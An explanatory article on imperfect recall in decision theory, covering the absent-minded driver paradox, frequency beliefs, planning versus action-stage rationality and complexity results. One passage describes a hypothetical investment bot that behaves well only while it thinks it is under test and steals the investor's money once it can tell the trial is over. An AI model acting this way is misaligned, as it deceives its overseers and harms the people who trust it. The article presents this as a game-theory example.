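# Imperfect recall: when an agent that forgets its own history may rationally repeat or undo its steps

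## What it means for a decision maker to forget its own past choices

In decision theory and game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once held, either about events or about its own choices. The mathematician Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades afterwards game theorists mostly studied perfect recall, where planning is simpler. If an agent never forgets, a plan that is best at the outset stays best at every later point the plan leads to, so it makes no difference when the agent decides. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) reopened the subject by showing that if the agent forgets, the best initial plan may not stay best.

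Most people know a mild case. A man takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning. Today he stands in the kitchen with the bottle in his hand and cannot say whether he has already had it. Two mornings fit what he sees: one in which he has not, and one in which he swallowed the tablet ten minutes ago. If he takes one now he may double the dose, and if he puts the bottle back he may miss it. An interviewee in *Medication Timing Errors for Parkinson's Disease*, a study of patients and caregivers in New Zealand, described the same lapse, forgetting "whether I have taken it or not". It can end badly. Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission*, went through 25 years of reports to US poison centers. Where the report recorded what went wrong, 13.9% of these hospital cases involved someone accidentally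 taking or giving a medicine twice. (Some of those were presumably mix-ups between two caregivers and not lapses of memory. The figure does not separate them.)

The man in the kitchen wants one tablet a day, and he wants this on either of the two mornings. Nothing is wrong with that preference, but he may still take two tablets if he forgets taking the first.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example has the same shape, with numbers attached. Late at night a man sits in a bar and plans his drive home along a highway. Home lies off the second exit, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits he cannot turn back, and he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The two exits look identical. At either of them he will be unable to tell which it is or to remember whether he has already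 passed one, and he knows this about himself while he is still in the bar. (Readers who find two exits hard to confuse may imagine that home is off the seventeenth.)

To get home, he has to drive on once and then turn off once, but he will have exactly the same evidence both times.

### Histories, information sets and the test for perfect recall

A decision tree shows everything that can happen in such a problem. It starts from a single point and branches wherever the agent has a choice or chance can produce different events. Every path ends in an outcome with a payoff. Only one path leads to each point, so each point represents a history, the full sequence of choices and events up to that moment. The driver's tree has two choice points and three endings. He chooses once at the start and, if he continues, a second time.

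An information set is a set of moments of choice that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. The driver has only one, which contains both exits. The agent knows which information set it is in but not which moment in the set it has reached, although it can hold beliefs about that. The same acts must be available at every moment in the set, because otherwise the agent could work out where it was from its options.

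An information set can contain several histories even when the agent has forgotten nothing. A card player who cannot see the opponent's hand, for example, cannot tell many histories apart because the player never knew the opponent's cards. Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish this from forgetting by comparing the agent's *experience* at each history, which is the ordered list of the information sets the agent has reached and the actions it took at them, ending with its current information set. An agent has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set have the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise.

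The card player passes this test because the opponent's hidden cards leave no trace in the player's experience. The driver fails it because his list of experiences differs between the two exits. The list is "exit" at the first and "exit, continued, exit" at the second, so he would know where he was if he still had it.

*Conditional Recall* (2025), drawing on a 1999 result by Ritzberger, divides perfect recall into three independent properties: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them.

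*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes a three-stage game tree in which an agent forgets an event it has seen. Chance first picks L or R with equal probability. The agent sees the result and chooses l or r. It then chooses A or B, remembering its own earlier choice but not what chance picked. The histories "L, then l" and "R, then l" therefore fall into one information set, even though the agent's experiences in them differ, because it saw L in one and R in the other.

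A decision maker can forget its own earlier choice even when chance plays no part. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who plays a coin-matching game against Alice. He must submit heads or tails in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, and he forfeits if the two moves disagree. On the day, he knows that he submitted a move but cannot remember which, so "submitted heads" and "submitted tails" are in the same information set.

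An agent is **absentminded** when it cannot tell whether it has already faced the choice in front of it. Formally, an information set contains both a history and an earlier part of that history, so a single path passes through the set twice. The driver's tree is the standard example. Fox and colleagues give Bob a second game, in which a coin starts heads up and he may turn it over or leave it. If he leaves it, he later sees heads, cannot remember whether he has already had his move, and decides again. If he turns the coin over this time, he incurs a penalty.

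In the first two trees, the agent always knows how far along it is but lacks some fact about its past. The absentminded agent doesn't know how far along it is. The man with the tablet bottle is also absentminded in this sense, at least if taking the tablet leaves the kitchen looking as it did before. Terms vary, and Fox and colleagues call both of the first two cases "forgetfulness", while *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) distinguishes them as "signal loss" and "A-loss recall".

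### Imperfect recall without a bad memory

An agent can have imperfect recall under these definitions even if its memory works well. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still be unable to infer from the pictures that he is at the seventeenth. They also discuss an older interpretation, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organization. Its members share the same interests and follow common instructions, but they act at different times and may be unable to tell each other what they have done. Two parents who both look after a child's medicine are such an organization. If they can't tell each other when they have given a dose, the child may get two, even if each parent remembers the morning perfectly.

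Some agents forget by design. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. The assistant then has to reason about how good the driver generally is, but privacy rules forbid it to store anything about them.

A language-model agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests, also fits the definition. The model chooses each step from its context alone, which is the text it receives for that step. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) notes that what the agent discards when it shortens that text no longer reaches the model in later steps. Different histories can therefore yield the same context, and those that do lie in one information set.

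Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent has no outside device for keeping track of past choices. A pill box with a compartment for each day would show whether today's pill had been taken, and a pebble moved onto the dashboard would remind the driver that he had already passed an exit. Such aids split the information set in two and so change the decision problem.

### Three kinds of policy

A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each act at each information set. A *pure* policy assigns one definite act to each information set. The driver has one information set and two acts, so he has two pure policies. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. He would like to continue and then exit, but no pure policy lets him do this, because it requires different acts at two moments he cannot tell apart.

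One way he could randomize is to toss a coin once, in the bar, and let the result fix a pure policy that he follows all night. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It gains him nothing over the best pure policy, because his expected payoff is an average of 1 and 0, which can't exceed 1. Likewise, no mixed strategy beats the best pure policy for a lone agent in any decision tree, forgetful or not.

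The other way is to randomize afresh at each visit, which game theorists call a behavioral strategy. Now the driver tosses the coin at every exit he comes to. With a fair coin he turns off at the first exit half the time and gets 0. A quarter of the time he continues and then turns off, and is home, for 4. In the remaining quarter he continues twice and gets the motel, for 1. That comes to 1.25, which is better than either pure policy. More generally, let p be the continuation probability, his chance of driving past an exit when he reaches one. The first exit then ends his trip with probability 1 − p, the second with probability p(1 − p), and he ends at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

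0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The timing of the coin tosses matters only if a path through the tree can meet the same information set twice. Otherwise, the agent needs at most one toss for each information set, so it could make all the tosses before setting out, write down the results and follow the list. Each such list is a pure policy, so tossing along the way is equivalent to picking a pure policy at random at the start, and some pure policy does at least as well. This argument fails for an absentminded agent, because the list has only one entry for both visits to an information set. Two separate tosses can come out differently, which allows the agent to continue on the first visit and exit on the second.

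Piccione and Rubinstein show the same thing algebraically in their proof of a result they credit to Isbell. Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff is a linear function of the act probabilities at any one information set. A linear function is highest at an endpoint, so the agent loses nothing by always choosing its best act there. The driver's formula contains p² because the same p may apply twice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general mark of absentmindedness: the payoff depends on the act probabilities at an information set raised to a power above one, so it can be highest at a probability between 0 and 1.

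Piccione and Rubinstein show that the driver's problem is one of many in which randomizing helps. Any tree with absentmindedness has some assignment of payoffs that makes randomizing afresh at each move strictly better than every pure policy. It is enough to reward only an ending that requires different acts at two visits to the same information set. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* (1994) gives a simple example. The agent gets 1 for doing a and then b, and 0 for anything else, but cannot tell its first move from its second. Both pure policies earn 0, while a fair coin toss at each move earns 1/4 on average.

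Without absentmindedness, a draw at the start can copy anything that fresh tosses achieve, but fresh tosses cannot always copy the draw if the agent forgets its own choice. Bob must submit a move and later confirm it, and he forfeits if the two differ. If he draws "heads both times" or "tails both times" with equal chance, he never forfeits. If he tosses a fair coin on each occasion, he forfeits half the time. Osborne and Rubinstein set a similar game as an exercise, in which a player wins only if its two moves match each other and also match an opponent's hidden move. One draw in advance secures a win with probability 1/2, and fresh tosses secure 1/4 at best. This difference matters because the player has to keep an opponent guessing. A lone agent can do as well with the best pure policy as with any draw made at the start, so the choice between an advance draw and fresh tosses can change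 its best attainable payoff only if it is absentminded.

### Which exit is this?

So far the driver has been in the bar, at the planning stage, where he can judge a policy as a whole. At the action stage he is at an exit and may reconsider, and for that he needs some view of which exit it is. Piccione and Rubinstein's main proposal is to count visits. Imagine the driver making the same trip again and again with the same policy. His belief that he is at a particular history should equal the share of all his visits to the information set that take place at that history:

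belief in h = P(h) / (sum of P(h′) over every history h′ in the information set),

where P(h) is the probability, judged from the start, that the policy leads through h. These are frequency beliefs.

The driver always reaches the first exit, so its probability is 1. He reaches the second only if he continues at the first, which has probability p. The formula therefore gives

belief in the first exit = 1 / (1 + p).

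When a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit comes to one, the probability that it is the first depends on p, his probability of continuing at each exit. If p = 2/3, the probability is 3/5. Over 300 trips, he reaches the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so 300 of about 500 visits are at the first. If he decides with a fair coin, the probability is 2/3. If he always continues, it is 1/2, because he passes both exits on every trip.

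Without absentmindedness, the formula is Bayes' rule, the usual way to update a belief on evidence. For the driver, as Piccione and Rubinstein warn, it resembles Bayes' rule only in notation, because the denominator is 1 + p and no probability exceeds 1. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues identify the denominator as the expected number of visits to the information set, which is 5/3 when p = 2/3, whereas the probability of getting there at least once is 1. These two numbers can differ only when a single trip can pass through the set more than once. Piccione and Rubinstein also thought a different rule was reasonable, one that assigns a weight to each whole trip and then divides it among that trip's visits, and they did not claim to know which rule was right.

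On either rule, the driver's belief about where he is depends on what he does at exits. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which underlies much of modern decision theory, the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. But whether the driver is at the second exit does depend on what he does, since he can be there only if he chose to continue at the first.

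## The view that a forgetful agent should follow the policy it would choose in advance

The driver can't work out how likely he is to be at the first exit until he knows how he behaves at exits. He can avoid this problem by choosing his behavior in advance, in the bar, where he knows his location. He picks the probability of continuing that gives the highest expected payoff and uses it at every exit he reaches.

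That probability is 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 4/3. By Isbell's result, this policy can beat every pure policy only because the driver is absentminded. Even so, he gets home on only two ninths of his trips. He ends up in the disastrous area on a third of them and at the motel on four ninths.

### The puzzle at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein first pose the puzzle for a driver who cannot randomize. He plans to continue at every exit, which is worth 1. On this plan he passes both exits on every trip, so when he comes to an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Leaving would bring 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, or 2 on average, so he would rather leave. But a driver who leaves at exits never reaches the second one, so this must be the first, and he ought to continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same reasoning.

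Coin tosses don't remove the problem. Suppose he planned p = 2/3 and, holding frequency beliefs, puts probability 3/5 on the first exit. Suppose also that he may now replace his whole rule, for this exit and any later one, with a new continuation probability q. From the first exit the new rule earns 4q − 3q², and from the second it earns 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. He therefore expects

3/5 · (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3q),

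which is highest at q = 1/3. There it comes to 1.8, against 1.6 if he stays with 2/3. More generally, a driver who gives the first exit probability a (at least 3/7) prefers q = (7a − 3)/(6a). That equals 2/3 only if a = 1, so he is content with his plan only if he is certain that he hasn't yet passed an exit.

People often abandon plans because their preferences change or because they learn something on the way. Someone who sets an early alarm and switches it off at six, for example, wants something different at six from what they wanted the night before. The driver still wants what he wanted in the bar, and he learns nothing new by reaching an exit, because he already knew in the bar that he would reach one.

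### The case for keeping to the plan

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the core of the argument for keeping to the original policy is that someone who has chosen the best policy need not check it again unless their information or tastes have changed. They call commitment to the policy that was best in advance "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but also say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

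The policy's results are a stronger argument. Over 300 trips, a driver who keeps to 2/3 collects about 400 in total. One who switches to 1/3 whenever he reaches an exit collects about 300, because he switches at the first exit and follows the new rule from there. At the exit he expects to gain 0.2 by switching, but the switch lowers his average by a third of a point per trip.

The driver's calculation at the exit went wrong because it treated the weights, 3/5 for the first exit and 2/5 for the second, as fixed. Those weights come from 300 arrivals at the first exit and 200 at the second, but 200 drivers reach the second exit only under the old rule. Under the new rule, about 100 do.

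Letting the weights change with the rule isn't enough to correct the sum. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, tried this and got a best p of about 0.53. The commenter attributed this to double counting, since a trip that passes both exits involves two decisions but pays only once. In the 300 trips under the 2/3 rule, the 200 that reach the second exit account for 400 of the 500 visits, and they are the only trips that pay anything. Counting a trip's payoff at every visit therefore gives an average of 1.6, but the driver is paid once per trip, for an average of 4/3.

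Dai's post uses updateless decision theory to argue for following the plan. In this theory, an agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and does not revise it after later observations. Dai writes the driver's trip as a small computer program that calls the driver's decision procedure once for each exit, with a separate random input each time. The procedure calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" on a third of its possible inputs, so it does that, without working out which exit the driver has reached. Aumann, Hart and Perry's 1997 paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denies that there is any paradox and has the driver judge his present act at the exit. Dai wondered why the paper had him do this when he could simply remember or recompute the plan.

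One commenter replied that a method which finds the right act without using the probability of being at the first exit doesn't satisfactorily explain what the driver should believe. Another thought the driver should decide first, because the probability depends on his decision and can't be calculated before it. This order is also convenient in practice. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a negotiator who faces a version of the driver's problem when deciding whether to accept offers, and can find the equilibria from the advance policy alone, without specifying what the negotiator believes about the date.

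*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the advance view as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point. That point may be hypothetical, so the driver need not actually have sat in the bar. As a general principle, the view also applies to Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds $1,000 and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The best advance policy is to take only the closed box. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, recommends taking both, since the closed box is already full or empty. But someone who takes both boxes can still keep to the driver's plan, because the driver's problem involves no predictor, and a driver who judges only his present act and holds frequency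 beliefs also has no reason to depart from 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the first round of critics, test the objection with a thought experiment. At each exit, a program computes the driver's policy and asks him whether to carry it out. If he types Y, the program does so. If he types N, it erases itself and leaves behind a rule that continues with some fixed probability from then on, say 1/3. A driver who believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit now expects 1.8 from N and 1.6 from Y, so he would maximize his expected payoff by discarding a program that computed the best policy.

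One can answer that a driver disposed to type N will type it at the first exit and average 1. That is correct, but it again relies on judging him from the bar, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a rational choice must look best from the chooser's current position.

### A definition that puts the policy first

Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, build the advance view into sequential equilibrium, a standard tool of game theory. A sequential equilibrium is, roughly, a set of policies that remain best at every information set, including those that play never reaches. The driver has no equilibrium under the unchanged definition if he holds frequency beliefs and is free to switch rules.

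Halpern and Pass first redefine the driver's beliefs as the probability of *reaching* each exit, given that the driver reaches the information set at all. Under the 2/3 policy, this is 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. Frequency beliefs instead give the probability of *being at* each exit, and must add up to 1. Halpern and Pass then value a policy from the point where each trip first enters the set. For the driver this is always the first exit, so each policy has the same value at the exit as in the bar, and 2/3 is still the best.

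The second change limits what the agent may switch to. The example is a game from Piccione and Rubinstein that involves forgetting but no absentmindedness. Chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. It can then stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. If it continues, it forgets what chance did and must choose L or R. After left, L gives 3 and R gives −6, while after right, L gives −2 and R gives 4. The best plan is to stop after left, and to continue and choose R after right, for an average payoff of 3.

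If chance goes left, the agent plans to stop and collect 2, although continuing and choosing L would bring 3. But switching only when chance goes left would mean choosing L after left and R after right, which no policy allows because the agent cannot tell those two moments apart. Halpern and Pass therefore let a switch affect a later information set only if every moment in that set comes after the switch. They also test changes at several information sets together, because testing one set at a time would not rule out an inferior plan (continue after left, stop after right, choose L) that averages 2.5.

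The definition gives someone who already doubts the advance view no independent reason to accept it, because it protects the plan by disallowing the switches that caused the trouble. Halpern and Pass openly say that their agent commits itself at the start. Their treatment of reconsideration does more to settle the dispute. They add to the driver's tree a small chance, at each exit, that he gets an opportunity to rethink. He can have only one such opportunity, and he remembers it from then on. As that chance shrinks toward zero, the best advance policy for the enlarged problem approaches continuing with probability 2/3 at ordinary exits and 1/3 after an opportunity to rethink.

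So each number is right for a different driver. A driver who rethinks on rare, random occasions and remembers doing so should switch to 1/3, but that memory gives him information the original driver lacks. If he rethinks at every exit and remembers nothing, he is back in the original problem, where the best rule is 2/3.

### Must the agent remember its plan?

An agent that forgets its past acts might well forget its plan too. Halpern and Pass point out that this would hardly matter with perfect recall, because the agent could work out the best policy again at each choice and follow it. If several policies tied for best, any of them would do.

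The driver can do this too. His payoff has a single peak, so the calculation gives 2/3 at either exit, and he needs only the map and the payoffs. He doesn't need to know how an earlier toss came out, because he tosses afresh. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) objects that a plan that randomly draws a whole list of acts at the outset, by contrast, implicitly assumes memory, since the agent must coordinate its acts across information sets.

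Recomputing can fail when plans tie. Halpern and Pass alter the left-or-right game so that its two sides mirror each other. After either move by chance, the matching choice yields 3 and the wrong one −6. The agent can now stop after left and go on to choose R after right, or do the reverse, and either plan averages 2.5. But an agent that reaches the second choice without remembering its plan cannot work out which one it was following, and if it guesses, it expects −1.5. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop at once on both sides and take the sure 2. It then loses half a point from forgetting the plan, on top of what it loses from forgetting the chance move. A fixed habit for breaking ties, such as always taking the first plan in alphabetical order, would recover that half point, provided the agent has the same habit each time.

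Larger problems may be too hard to solve again at every step. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 benchmark study that finding the best advance policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every problem as problems grow. In their tests, the commercial solver Gurobi, which guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, failed to converge on anything beyond tiny instances. They settle for policies that pass a local test of optimality, and one problem can have several of these. An agent that searched again at each visit might find different ones and so follow no single policy. Such an agent would be much safer writing the policy down once, even if it can't record anything else.

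### What forgetting costs

If the driver could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would pass the first exit, take the second and get a payoff of 4. Without memory, his best expected payoff is 4/3. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio of the first figure to the second, which is 3 for the driver.

The comparison restores only what the agent once knew, not facts it never learned. In one example, the forgetful agent can earn at most 2/3. With its memory restored it earns 3/2, and if it could also see a chance event that had been hidden from it, it would earn 2. Only the improvement from 2/3 to 3/2 counts toward the value of recall.

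For a lone agent that follows its best policy, they trace the whole loss to absentmindedness and chance. If a problem has neither, the ratio is exactly 1, because the agent can pick the best ending in advance and follow the one path that leads to it without remembering its earlier steps.

Absentmindedness lowers the payoff an agent can expect when the best ending requires different acts at moments the agent can't tell apart. Berker and colleagues measure this with a coefficient for each ending. The coefficient for the driver's home depends on the path there, which continues at one of two visits and exits at the other. Tossing a fair coin at each visit matches these proportions and gets him home with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, so the value of recall is at most 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. The actual value is 3 because some trips that miss home end at the motel, which has a positive payoff.

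Forgetting can lower the expected payoff far more in longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it chooses L in the first half of n rounds and R in the second half, gets 0 otherwise, and forgets everything between rounds. Its best policy is to flip a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For ten rounds that is less than one in a thousand, while an agent with memory would succeed every time.

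Chance causes a loss when the agent forgets something it saw. In another example, chance picks one of n acts, and the agent sees which and must copy it twice. By the second time, it has forgotten what it saw, so it succeeds with probability 1/n and the value of recall is n. Berker and colleagues show that the two bounds multiply when a problem contains both absentmindedness and chance. Both bounds can grow without limit, so the loss can too. They also prove that calculating the value of recall is NP-hard, and so is choosing which memories to restore when the agent can recover only some of them.

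More memory never hurts a lone agent that follows its best policy, since it can ignore what it remembers, but it can hurt an agent that interacts with others. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot, Bobble, that Alice can test before investing. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, cheating is risky because it may be caught during the trial, when there is nothing to steal. So it behaves well throughout, Alice invests, and both gain. If Bobble can remember, it will behave well during the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both worse off than if Bobble forgot.

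## The view that it should judge only the present act

When the driver thinks about replacing 2/3 with 1/3 at an exit, he assumes that his new rule will also govern the next exit, if there is one. But in passages that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, not what he does at the other, "where he isn't". He should therefore take his conduct at the other exit as given, much like the payoffs, and ask only whether to turn off now.

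Defenders of this view add a second premise: because the exits look identical, the driver knows that whatever reasoning convinces him at one would convince him at the other. So what he expects to do at the other exit has to match what he finds best at this one.

### Reconsidering one exit at a time

Suppose the driver planned to continue with probability 2/3, so that frequency beliefs put him at the first exit with probability 3/5. If he turns off now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second:

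3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6.

If he continues from the second exit, he gets the motel, worth 1. If he continues from the first, he comes to the second and follows his plan there, which takes him home a third of the time and to the motel otherwise, for an average of 2. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are worth the same, as is any random mixture of them, including the one he planned, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He expected 1.8 from switching to 1/3 only because he assumed that switching at the first exit would also change what he did at the second.

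No other plan has this property. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other exit, turning off is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). Continuing is better at q = 1/2 (2 versus 1.33), while turning off is better at q = 1 (2 versus 1). The two are equal only at q = 2/3, so this is the only plan he can expect to follow and have no reason to change. A policy is *stable* in this sense if no single act is worth changing while the agent's other acts follow the policy.

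The equality gives the driver limited guidance. If he is indifferent between turning off and continuing, he has no positive reason to do either with any particular probability, and if he turned off every time he would never get home. The second premise is supposed to rule out always turning off, because a driver whose reasoning told him to turn off would have to expect the same of himself at the other exit, which would give him a reason to continue.

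This view does not help a driver who cannot randomize. In the forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai points out that neither always exiting nor always continuing is stable for him, although always continuing is the better plan. Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is strongest in this case, and they see no reason for a definition of rational behavior to require that the agent have a coin.

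The agreement between plan and act on this highway holds generally when the agent can randomize. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) say in *The Forgetful Passenger* that whatever is best at the planning stage is also best, in their sense, at the action stage. This result depends on the usual assumption that each moment of choice belongs to exactly one information set. Board drops that assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a counterexample.

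### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, gets the same answer by replacing the driver with two agents who share his payoffs but don't control each other. Chance places one agent at the first exit and the other at the second, with equal odds either way, and neither learns the result. Each agent acts at most once, so neither is absentminded.

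With two agents, frequency beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, which they only resembled in the driver's case. If both agents continue with probability 2/3, a given agent gets to act at the first exit with probability 1/2 and at the second with probability 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3. The agent therefore gets to act with probability 5/6, and if it does, it is at the first exit with probability 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 3/5.

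If the agents continue with probabilities p and q, their average payoff is 2p + 2q − 3pq. When both probabilities are 2/3, neither agent can raise this payoff by changing its own probability alone. This is the only equilibrium in which they behave alike, and its average payoff is 4/3, the same as that of the driver's best plan.

But the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always turns off. Half the time the one who continues comes first, the other then turns off for home, and they get 4. Otherwise the one who turns off comes first and they get 0. The average is 2, and neither agent can raise it by acting differently.

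The driver can't earn 2 on average, because he would have to know which of the two agents he was. Piccione and Rubinstein use this against the claim that Gilboa has found the correct form of the driver's problem. They also find it hard to believe that anyone at an exit would think of himself as one of two selves, each taking the other as fixed. The two-agent game better describes Isbell's organization, whose members could do better than any single driver by agreeing beforehand that one always continues and the other always turns off.

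### How far ahead a present decision can reach

The driver has only one information set, so his later choices all fall under the same rule as the present one. In other problems, an agent might hope that a decision now will change what it does later at a different information set. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, allows this only for information sets that the agent's plan would never have led to. At one of those, the agent can tell it has left the plan. Anywhere else, it will assume it has kept to the plan and act accordingly.

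Battigalli's example resembles the left-or-right game that Halpern and Pass discuss. The agent can stop at once and get 3, or play. If it plays, the game goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. It can then leave with 2, or continue, in which case it forgets the direction and must choose L or R. Choosing L after left yields 5, choosing R after right yields 6, and the wrong choice yields nothing. The best plan, which averages 4, is to play, leave after left, and continue and choose R after right.

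If chance goes left, the agent should leave with 2, as planned. Going on and choosing L would bring 5, which seems to give it a reason to abandon its plan. But by the time it has to choose between L and R, it will have forgotten that chance went left. It will see nothing unusual, infer from its plan that chance went right, and choose R, for a payoff of 0.

The same reasoning also allows a worse plan, which is to go on after left, leave after right, and choose L, for an average of 3.5. After right, the agent would like to go on and choose R for 6, but it expects to choose L, so it leaves. Battigalli's test does exclude stopping at once for 3. A purely act-by-act test would allow it if the agent expected to leave with 2 after either left or right. Under Battigalli's rule, the agent can revise all its later choices together, because an agent following the plan to stop would never reach them,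 and it then sees that playing is worth 4.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for teams that communicate badly, but doubt that it covers every kind of forgetting. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to signal "fire". Likewise, an agent may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion it drew. Battigalli replies that an agent with such a signal faces a different decision problem, which the tree should represent.

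### A bad habit that no single act can improve

Suppose an agent chooses A or B, forgets doing so, and then faces the same choice again. Choosing A both times is worth 1, choosing B both times is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth 0. For example, a man might put away a pair of gloves one at a time, some days apart, either in a drawer (A) or in a cupboard where they dry better (B). The gloves are no use to him if they are in different places.

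He has always used the drawer. When he holds one glove, he assumes that the other is in the drawer or will end up there. Putting this one in the cupboard would split the pair and be worth 0, whereas the drawer is worth 1, so he chooses the drawer. He reasons the same way about the other glove. The policy is therefore stable, even though keeping both gloves in the cupboard would be worth 2. He would make the same choice if he knew that this was the second glove and had forgotten only where he put the first.

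Even his worst policy, using the cupboard a third of the time, is stable. For the glove in his hand, the drawer is worth 2/3 · 1 and the cupboard 1/3 · 2. These are equal, so he has no reason to change, although any other frequency would give him a higher average than 2/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply to this kind of case that, because the agent is absentminded, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". The man therefore has to choose BB over AA at the planning stage. Once he has planned on the cupboard, that policy is stable too, and he will keep to it. Battigalli likewise holds that a plan both gives the agent instructions and coordinates what it expects of itself at different moments. He notes that this coordination requires the agent to remember its plan.

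The reply works for an agent that planned well and remembers its plan or can work it out again. It doesn't help an agent that drifted into AA without planning, because judging only the present act preserves that agent's habit, whether good or bad. Piccione and Rubinstein also question the premise that a change of mind now is a single event, with no bearing on what the agent will do when the same circumstances return. Aumann, Hart and Perry had called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process", and Piccione and Rubinstein ask what equally mysterious process persuades an agent that this premise is true.

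### Stable policies as flat points on a curve

The gloves show what goes wrong in general. The expected payoff of any policy, like the driver's, is a polynomial in the act probabilities. If the man uses the cupboard with probability b, his expected payoff is

(1 − b)² + 2b² = 1 − 2b + 3b².

The driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², has slope 4 − 6p. At any exit, the advantage of continuing over turning off is that slope divided by 1 + p, so judging one act at a time amounts to measuring the slope. The advantage and the slope are both zero at p = 2/3.

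The best policy is always stable. If the agent shifts a probability slightly, the payoff changes by the sum of the effects of making that shift at each visit alone, plus a much smaller amount from making it at several visits together. So if changing a single act were worthwhile, a small shift in the whole policy would be too, and the policy would not have been the best.

The converse fails because a large shift can raise the payoff even when a small one lowers it. If the man moves from always using the drawer to using the cupboard with probability b, his payoff changes by −2b + 3b². The first term is the loss from split pairs, and the second is the gain from making both changes together. The gain exceeds the loss only if b is greater than 2/3, so an agent that experiments with the cupboard only occasionally finds that each experiment lowers its payoff.

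Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the stable policies are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of the polynomial, where no small permitted change to the policy raises the polynomial's value to first order. For a single probability, either the curve is flat at that point, or the policy is at 0 or 1 and the curve rises only toward values outside that range. The gloves example has three such points, at b = 0, 1/3 and 1, and the best policy is b = 1.

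Polynomials can also be converted into decision problems. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of maximizing 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. In a tree for this problem, the agent has three information sets, at which it says yes with probabilities x, y and z respectively. Chance picks one of two branches with equal odds. On one, the agent receives 4 if it says yes twice at the first set and once at the second. On the other, it receives −6 if it says yes once at each of the three sets. Every other ending gives 0, so the expected payoff equals the polynomial.

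Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over such a region. With perfect recall, an agent can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The 2023 paper shows that with imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard even in trees three moves deep with a single information set. Without absentmindedness, it is still NP-hard in trees four moves deep with two acts at each information set. Accepting a slightly worse policy does not generally make the problem easier, because even deciding whether a target payoff is attainable or out of reach by some fixed margin is NP-complete.

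Stable policies are easier to approximate. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a policy a short way in the direction that improves it fastest, and it gets within a tolerance ε of a KKT point in time polynomial in 1/ε. One pass up and one pass down each of these trees is enough to compute all the slopes.

### What the solvers found

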